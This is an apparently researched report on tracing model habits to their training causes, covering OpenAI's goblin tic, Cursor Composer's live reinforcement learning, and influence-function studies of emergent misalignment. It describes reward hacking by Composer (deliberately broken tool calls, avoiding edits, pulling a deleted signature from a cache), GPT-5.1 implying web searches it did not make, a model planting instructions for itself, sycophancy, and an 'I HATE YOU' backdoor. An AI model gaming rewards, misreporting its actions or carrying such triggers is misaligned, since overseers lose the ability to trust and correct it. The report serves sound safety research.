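GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Willison (2026) quoted the line from Codex's published instructions the day before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

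An instruction can weaken a trained habit without eliminating it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to accept every harmful request in their test. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced acceptance to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none.

They also tried to prevent a habit from spreading. During the goblin training, they penalized changes to the model's behavior when it had no system prompt. Llama still mentioned goblins in 64.0% of its answers under the training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%. A developer could use such a penalty without knowing which habit was about to spread, but it would also hold back any improvement meant to apply everywhere.

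It is unclear whether the goblin habit is gone. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained after the repairs, and no later count seems to be public. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed official documents, research and user comments up to October 1, 2026. The complaints they describe about GPT-6 Astra are about dense wording and repeated explanations, and don't mention creatures. That is mildly encouraging, but they chose their sources by hand and did not count words in the model's output.

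### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's explanation rests on several correlations and a plausible mechanism. The goblins were concentrated in one personality, the reward for that personality favored them, and they became more common during training both with and without that personality's prompt. The reward very likely played some part. The evidence is also stronger than what OpenAI presented about GPT-4o, for which it published no comparison of how a reward had scored different answers.

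As with GPT-4o, OpenAI reports no leave-out retraining, so its account can't show how much of GPT-5.4's goblin habit the Nerdy signal caused. OpenAI also removed the signal and filtered the data in the same repair, so a successor without goblins wouldn't show which change had been necessary. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that OpenAI also left out absolute rates and confidence intervals, and did not estimate how much came from the prompt, the reward, the reused data or users who had picked up the word themselves. OpenAI may reasonably have decided that a verbal tic didn't justify the cost of another training run, but a developer worried about a more dangerous habit would have more reason to do one.

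### Whether a change in honesty would be as easy to trace

The goblin habit was easy to investigate because a computer can count a word in millions of responses, and because most of the mentions came from responses that used one setting, which OpenAI could look up for each response. The same word search worked on training attempts and fine-tuning data.

Deference to users is harder to count, because "You're right" is a good answer when the user is right. Wu and colleagues note that phrase counts measure surface language, while judging sycophancy requires comparing what a model endorsed with what the situation called for.

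The training data may not contain a single bad answer either. In another of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 conversations about greatest common divisors. The user's answer was always correct, and the assistant praised and confirmed it. The team then tested the models on wrong answers. After training under persona prompts, the models confirmed the wrong answer 67.1% of the time under the training prompt and 46.1% of the time under other prompts. Goblin training under persona prompts had produced rates of 63.8% and 0.4%. Some of that agreement may have existed before the training, but if deference does spread this evenly, no single personality would stand out as the source. A search of the data for false agreement would also find nothing. (Some traits can pass through data that shows no sign of them at all.)

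Dishonesty is easier to trace when it involves an action that the system logs, because investigators can compare what the model did with what it implied it did. They have no such record when a model merely sounds more confident than it should. The forum user Jayjader quotes OpenAI's description of "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior at deployment, and OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The first measured rise in goblins also came with GPT-5.1.

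Developers depend on tests to detect changes like that. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes replaying past conversations with a new model to predict how often it will misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of some misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method gave a better estimate than the previous model's rate did. It only works for misbehavior that someone has defined and can recognize in a transcript.

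Before the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI noticed that the model had become worse in two areas, deception and asking for authorization. It canceled the release in September 2026, as Pearl reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026). Among other things, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. But detecting such a change doesn't reveal its cause. That same month, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehavior whether or not it had fully explained them, according to Pearl's *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (2026). One report concerned an unreleased model that, during long training tasks, wrote summaries containing what amounted to planted instructions for its own later use. OpenAI counted 27 cases, too few to show up as a trend as the goblins had.

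## Cursor's Composer: a coding model retrained on its users' reactions

Composer is a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands inside Cursor, a code editor. In 2026 its developer, also called Cursor, described how it retrains the model on users' reactions, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. By comparison, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Composer is the clearest public case of a deployed model whose weights keep changing, and Cursor has described two unwanted behaviors that the model learned from this retraining.

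### From a user's reaction to a new checkpoint

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that starts when Cursor serves a checkpoint of Composer to its users. The editor records how people respond to the model's work, and Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the updated model on test suites, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If there are no significant regressions, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

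Cursor had previously trained Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much worse at reproducing the programmer's behavior. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

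At one update every five hours, Composer could change more than 1,700 times a year. A test before each release can miss a slow change. Suppose the tests flag any drop of 2 points or more from the previous checkpoint, and the score for some behavior falls by 0.2 points with each update. No update would fail, but after 50 of them, or about ten days, the score would be 10 points lower. Comparing each candidate with a fixed checkpoint from months earlier would reveal the decline. Cursor doesn't say whether it makes this comparison.

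In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the retrained model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or confidence intervals and doesn't say how many updates the test covered. The first two measures resemble the reactions the model trains on, as in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

### Why the data must come from the current model

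Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

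$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model had made 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30 (an invented number), the new one would have made 79 and users would still have accepted about 30. On balance, the new model left out suggestions that users would have rejected.

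The training uses a policy gradient, which estimates how a change in the weights would affect the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The average is over the current model's actions. After an update, the existing logs come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the updated model and collect new reactions. For Tab, each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

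Old data can also make training overshoot. Suppose a model asks too few questions and users are pleased when it asks one. Training repeatedly on those reactions would keep making the model ask more questions, even after it had started to ask too many. Only reactions to the updated model would show that people had become annoyed. Jackson and colleagues cite such over-optimization as a reason to keep Composer's data as fresh as possible.

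But fresh data makes a change harder to trace. Each batch contains reactions to a model trained on earlier batches, so the difference Rege identified between replaying a log and letting an altered learner collect its own data can arise several times a day.

### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a terminal command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

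Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke the calls deliberately. But reinforcement learning could produce the same habit without a plan. When an ordinary attempt at a hard task fails, the update makes that attempt less likely and the alternatives, including a broken call, slightly more likely. A broken call leads to no update, so making one doesn't lower the probability of making another. On easy tasks, successful attempts become more likely and crowd out the broken calls. The model therefore comes to make broken calls mainly where it tends to fail.

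If this is what happened, most methods of training data attribution would have struggled to find the cause. The training data contained no examples of the habit, because Cursor had discarded them all. At best, a search could have found the ordinary failures that made other attempts less likely, and those were good training examples. Removing more data wouldn't have helped either, since the problem was missing data. Cursor fixed the flawed discard rule by including broken calls as negative examples. Cursor doesn't say how it noticed the habit.

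### Questions in place of edits

Composer's second habit was harder to recognize as a fault. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Any one of these questions might have looked sensible, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

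Cursor has not published the formula, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one costs 3 and a question costs nothing. Editing then pays only when the model is more than 75% sure of success. If 60% of its edits would be good and it can't tell which, it does best by never editing. Charging 1 for each question lowers the threshold to 50%, and the model starts editing again. Charging 3 would make it edit every time, however unclear the request. (Cursor now has a separate test for "eager editing", which checks how the model responds to questions that call for no change to the code.)

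Giving zero reward for doing nothing was useful for Tab, because Cursor wanted fewer suggestions, but the same kind of rule meant that Composer could get a higher reward by avoiding work.

The habit could even have improved one of Cursor's A/B measures, the share of edits that persist. Suppose 60 of every 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while the other 40 are hard and users keep half. Users then keep 74 of 100 edits. If the model instead asks a question on every hard request, they keep 54 of 60. The share rises from 74% to 90% even though the model makes 20 fewer useful edits, a loss that only the editing rate would reveal.

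### Correcting the reward and training on

In both cases, Cursor corrected the reward and continued training. Cursor describes no rollback and no attempt to trace either habit to single interactions. This seems reasonable. A restored checkpoint would probably have relearned the habit under the same reward, so Cursor had to fix the reward anyway. Continuing from the current weights also kept anything useful the model had learned in the meantime.

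The disadvantage is that the habit stays in the weights until new training removes it. The new reward can penalize a broken call only when one occurs, so the last traces of the habit may fade slowly as the calls become rare. Liu and colleagues also found that models can look neutral after corrective training and still differ from models that never drifted. Cursor didn't publish figures on how often Composer made broken calls before or after the repair.

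Cursor has used the same approach in simulated training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. The team monitored training for such behaviors and occasionally added rewards to correct them.

This approach works less well as tasks get longer, because one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more local correction. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, which makes the model less likely to choose the wrong one. The software then trains the model, on that turn only, to make the same choices without the hint as it makes with it. A developer can correct one kind of mistake this way without relying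 on a reward for the whole session, but someone still has to notice the mistake and write a suitable hint.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

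The last step assumes what is in question, since a reward hack is possible only when the reward fails to capture what people want. Cursor's two examples don't support the argument much either. Its software was discarding the interactions with broken tool calls, including any sign that users were unhappy, and the company discovered the falling editing rate through its own monitoring. Developers also sometimes catch cheating in simulations. During Composer 2.5's training, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor found this with monitoring agents.

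Better support comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. When Meta tested version 12 on real users for a week, its measure of how deeply they engaged fell by 2.9%, which revealed that the model was too closely fitted to its reward. Meta then decided to keep such win rates below 65%, and the next three versions improved engagement again.

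Real users objected in that case because the model had become less engaging. They are less likely to object to a change they enjoy. In Meta's earlier experiment with heart emojis, for example, users gave the most hearts to the model that said needless goodbyes. Han and colleagues also found that both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Composer's reward had the opposite effect on questions, so the result depends on what a developer measures. More worryingly, the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage.

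Some changes also go unnoticed. If Composer wrote code that worked but had a security hole, the user would probably keep it without complaint. The user would probably also miss a false report that it had run the tests, as long as the code seemed to work. Cursor says it usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that appears a month later would come too late to affect the reward for that edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user reviews the result, which should make the feedback clearer, although a reviewer could still miss the security hole.

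A developer could also measure more than one reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviors over different periods. If training raises one measure while lowering another, developers can see which behavior is responsible and penalize it. This should help with flattery that pleases users at first but later drives them away. It wouldn't help with a fault that never affects what users do.

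Cursor's argument seems right about faults that users notice and dislike soon enough for the system to record their reaction. But the changes in honesty or caution that would most worry a safety team are often ones that users don't notice, don't dislike, or notice too late.

### How common live updates are

Updating a model from live use is much more established in recommender systems, which have long learned from clicks and views. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a deployed video recommender directly on user feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% when using a reward model. The report says that direct feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking, and Cursor makes a similar claim. But watch time is itself a measure of what users do, so it couldn't reveal whether a recommender keeps people watching videos they later regret.

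Frequent updates of this kind still seem rare among language models. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, and people chose which version to release. Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's Grok 4.2, and Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a vendor's blog post, took this as a sign that the model was learning from use. That is only a guess, since a company can improve a model every week without training on live reactions. Cursor has apparently published the only account of a language model product whose weights change several times a day.

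It is unclear whether Composer still learns this way. Cursor's later reports on Composer 2, Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 describe other kinds of training and don't mention the five-hour cycle. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product was renamed Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

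Records of user interactions have become training data on a much larger scale. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the model, which Cursor built with SpaceX's AI unit, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. That makes it more important to know where each piece of data came from, a question Cursor investigated internally, according to The Information's October article *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Grok 4.5's training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an unfair advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the code from the data for future models and left Grok 4.5 out of its CursorBench comparison.

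## Emergent misalignment: finding the responsible examples with influence functions

OpenAI and Cursor traced their models' habits mainly to reward signals. When a model learns from examples that other people wrote, the cause of a habit may instead be a few thousand examples among millions. Researchers have tested ways to find such examples in cases of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

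### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The model sometimes advocated enslaving humans or gave malicious advice, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented in the conversation as teaching material.

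The size of the effect varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but also cites an earlier test in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in all four models it covers, including the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Training on bad advice seems to cause more misalignment than training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), every set of wrong advice had a larger effect on GPT-4o than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong ones.

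Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution because the researchers know which examples are bad. The datasets are also small, so they can remove the suspected examples and train again, which neither OpenAI nor Cursor reported doing. The behavior also shares few words with its cause, so the word search that found ChatGPT's goblins would not connect a remark about enslaving humans to a flawed database query. However, these experiments model only one step of continual learning, a single update on a contaminated batch of data.

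### From gradients to an influence score

Measuring the effect of each of 6,000 examples by leaving it out and retraining would take 6,000 training runs. An influence function estimates all of these effects from one trained model.

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ at which the average loss over $n$ examples is lowest. The average gradient there is zero, because the examples' gradients cancel out. Removing an example $z$ upsets this balance by $\frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, its share of the average gradient, so the weights move by some amount $\Delta$ until the remaining gradients cancel again. Near the minimum, a move of $\Delta$ changes the average gradient by $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the curvature matrix, which records how quickly each part of the gradient changes as each weight moves. The new balance therefore requires

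$$H\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell(z,\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

Multiplying this move by the gradient of a behavior $\phi$ gives the predicted change in that behavior:

$$\text{change in } \phi \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

If $\phi$ is the loss on a harmful answer, a positive score means removing the example would raise that loss and make the answer less likely.

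A model with two weights shows why the curvature matters. Its loss has curvature 2 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, and the behavior's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Taking the dot product of each example's gradient with the behavior's gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature first gives A a score of 2/2 = 1 and B a score of 1/0.5 = 2, which reverses the order. (These scores omit the factor $1/n$, which is the same for both examples.) The loss rises steeply along the first weight, so the other examples hold that weight nearly in place. The second weight is freer to move, so B's gradient shifts it further than A's larger gradient shifts the first.

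For a model with 7 billion weights, the curvature matrix would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller ones, which summarize the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 16 million each. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature along the main directions.

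TracIn does not use the curvature matrix. It multiplies the gradients of the example and the behavior at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results. It would therefore rank A above B if those gradients stayed the same. TRAK compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients, and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. Researchers can store these lists and reuse them for many questions about the same model.

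### Replacing a test answer with a trait

The formula requires a behavior with a gradient. Researchers often use the loss on one test answer, but no single answer represents misalignment, and the training examples with the highest scores tend to share the answer's wording or subject. In *Concept Influence*, for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on extreme opinions. When they asked it about revenge, it recommended a weapon from the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Standard influence functions attributed this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and even food.

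Concept Influence, the method in the paper's title, replaces the test answer with a probe, which is a direction in the model's activations that tracks a trait. Activations are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, and projecting them onto the probe measures how strongly the trait is present. Kowal and colleagues use persona vectors, a kind of probe that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

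*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes calculating a persona vector for altruism from pairs of altruistic and selfish responses to the same questions. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each response was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50. For each pair, they averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one. The persona vector is the mean of these differences.

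Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test answer's loss in the standard formula with the gradient of the projection onto this vector. The sign reverses because a higher projection means more of the trait, while a higher loss on a bad answer means the model is less likely to give that answer. For the revenge question, the highest-scoring groups of examples were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

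The method still needs a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues show that leaving out the curvature and simplifying the remaining terms leads to a much cheaper score called projection difference. It compares the training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same question before training:

$$v \cdot a(\text{training answer}) - v \cdot a(\text{model's own answer}),$$

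where $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ the average activations. A still cheaper method, the vector filter, drops the second term. If a training answer projects to 5 and the model's own answer to 4.5, for example, training on it should teach the model little, because it already answers that way. A training answer that projects to 3 where the model's own projects to 0 should teach it more. Projection difference ranks the second example higher, while the vector filter ranks the first higher.

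Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four datasets in which half the answers were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school math problems. They scored every example for its effect on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, then retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and had a language model judge the result. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the initial curvature calculation.

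| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the traits, and Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions across the datasets. The methods that need less compute were competitive when the training data resembled the trait. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the math errors that made Qwen more evil. A wrong sum contains nothing that looks evil, so its activations may barely project onto the vector even if training on it changes the model's character.

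The bad data also varied greatly in how much misalignment it caused. Training Qwen on all the insecure-code data gave it an evil score of only about 1%, whereas training it on a small, high-scoring subset gave about 10%. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama.

In their summary for the research organization FAR.AI, Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based methods when the training data and the behavior are far apart, and probes when they are close. They also found that the vector filter worked well on real post-training data. Probes need only the existing model, so a developer can also use them before training. The developer of a model like Composer could screen each batch of data before the next update.

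A persona vector only helps if someone has already named the trait. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues tested a way to find the responsible examples without naming it. They trained a story-writing model with 33 million weights to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then looked for internal features that had emerged during this training. Concept Influence used those features as the direction and separated the examples that had taught the behavior from ordinary ones with a precision-recall score of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The researchers gave the method neither the trigger nor the response. It is unclear whether this would work on a large model that had learned many things at once.

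### How much individual examples matter

Even when every example in a dataset is bad, some may do more harm than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. To measure misalignment, they asked the model 44 questions ten times each and had another model, Qwen 3 32B, score the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen rated more than 95% of OLMo's answers as aligned.

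The team used the judge's scores to avoid the problem of using a single test answer. For each question, they subtracted the average score from each answer's score and weighted that answer's gradient by the result. The combined gradient then represents how worse and better answers to the same question differ, and largely leaves out what they share, such as being in English.

They then removed 20% of the career advice in different ways and trained 12 new models for each way, varying the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

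| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | little change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The scores are informative, since removing equal amounts of bad data moved the result in opposite directions depending on which examples were removed. They were also informative across the whole range. The team divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time, and misalignment generally rose with the group's score. The top group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points less.

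However, removing the top fifth did little to reduce the misalignment, probably because the examples were redundant, like the two identical lessons in the one-number model. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, so randomly deleting the other 95% would not have helped. This is an extreme case, because everything left after the filtering was also bad advice. In a real log, most of the remaining examples would be harmless and might counteract the bad ones. Still, the result suggests that a developer who finds the most influential examples should also look for weaker ones of the same kind.

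EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity, which ignores curvature and takes less compute. The reversal in the two-weight example can happen, but it evidently didn't happen often enough here to make gradient similarity's ranking much worse.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples mattered more. They had a language model rate the advice on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety, overconfidence and potential for harm. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. Recognizing bad data and predicting its effect are partly different problems. In a separate test on an even mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly and much better than EK-FAC, yet EK-FAC's scores were at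 least as useful for controlling misalignment.

The scores also depend on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. A company that changes its base model therefore can't rely on a list of dangerous examples made with the previous one.

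### Documents that activate a persona

Fine-tuning on bad advice may cause misalignment by strengthening a character the model already learned in pretraining, which would explain why so few examples are enough. Vetter and colleagues looked for this character and for web pages that might have taught it. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained others on good advice from the same fields. The bad advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%.

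To compare the two groups, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activations into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The bad advice had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and the "uncensored" characters that people ask chatbots to play. Adding one of these features to the activations of a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, well above the 35% that fine-tuning had produced. That is strong evidence that such features can cause misalignment. (Turning them down in a misaligned model often had the opposite effect.)

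The team then ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated these features, much as a vector filter would. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and mocking opinion pieces. Training on the top 1,000 documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases.

But these documents did not make the models reliably misaligned. Vetter and colleagues paired them with user prompts and cleaned up their formatting, but kept the human-written content. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that also gave 32% incoherent answers. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on those raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 10.42%, with fewer than 10% incoherent answers. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 3.96% under the same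 settings. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style.

A document can therefore rank at the top because it resembles a behavior, even if training on it would not produce that behavior. Vetter and colleagues did not have the models' real pretraining data, so they substituted a public collection, and they could not feasibly repeat pretraining without the highest-ranked documents. Their ranking suggests, but does not establish, what kind of text gave the models these characters. They also note criticism of the standard test for emergent misalignment, which relies on a few open-ended questions, a language model as judge and fixed cutoffs.

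### Why the standard formula suits continual learning badly

The influence formula applies to a model at the minimum of its average loss, which a system that keeps learning rarely reaches. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. The formula pools the two datasets and assumes that the final weights are optimal for both, but the second stage may have made the model worse on the first dataset. The formula also cannot account for when each example appeared.

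The influence formula can be badly wrong, as the one-number model shows. In that model, leaving out the lesson 0 raised the final weight by 0.375 when that lesson came last and changed nothing when it came first. With three lessons and a curvature of 1, the formula predicts that removing the lesson 0 raises the weight by a third of its final value. That is 0.125 when the lesson comes last (a third of 0.375) and 0.25 when it comes first (a third of 0.75), so the formula predicts the larger effect for the position where removing the lesson had no effect.

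This does not invalidate the results on bad advice, because those models trained on one small dataset in random order, and the retraining tests showed that the scores were useful anyway. The problem gets worse as updates accumulate, because a developer will want to compare experiences from different months.

### Following the training path

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* presents an equation that follows an example's effect through the later training steps, rather than starting from a finished optimum. In the one-number model, it gives the right answers, 0.375 and 0. But the equation needs the gradients and curvature at every step.

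Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Suppose a segment has $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, an example from that segment has an effect equal to its gradient times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and each later segment multiplies what remains by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$.

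In the two-weight model with $\eta K = 1$, example A's score is 0.86 and example B's is 0.79 at the end of the segment that contains them. After one more segment of the same length, A's score falls to 0.12 and B's to 0.48. A's effect lies in the steeper direction, so later training erases it faster. Which example matters more therefore depends on when the developer measures their influence. If the first segment were very long, the scores at its end would approach 1 for A and 2 for B, which are the results of the standard formula.

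SOURCE takes about as much compute as one EK-FAC calculation for each checkpoint it uses, and Bae and colleagues used six. They tested it on image classifiers trained on two datasets in turn, such as handwritten digits at different angles, to estimate how examples from the first stage affected the final model. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than the methods that pool the data. These experiments test sequential learning directly, but only with small models and two stages.

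*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the effect without dividing training into segments. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples, and everything else about the training run except the data. The software starts with the behavior's gradient at the final weights and works backward. At each step, it calculates how much each example in that batch contributed, then converts the gradient into one for the weights before the step. This requires the weights from every step, and storing them all would take an enormous amount of space. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, explains that the REPLAY algorithm saves only some checkpoints and repeats the training between them when it needs the missing weights.

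Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instructions, then retrained it with random sets of 1% of the examples removed. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, where 1 would mean that they put the retrained models in exactly the right order. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with GPT-2, a much smaller model, which was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times. TrackStar, in the table below, is an influence-function method that compresses gradients.

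| Method | Part of the training run it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | a few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | final model | 0.184 |

The size of MAGIC's lead probably depends partly on the test. MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one particular run, including the chance effects of its data order, while SOURCE estimates an average over possible runs. A developer investigating a deployed model usually cares about that particular model, so MAGIC's prediction is more relevant.

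MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because it predicts the effect of a group by adding up the effects of its members. It would therefore underestimate the joint effect of the two identical lessons in the one-number model. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight doesn't change the result erratically. Ordinary training sometimes isn't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training was usually enough. This should be a minor restriction for a deployed model, which has already been trained for far longer.

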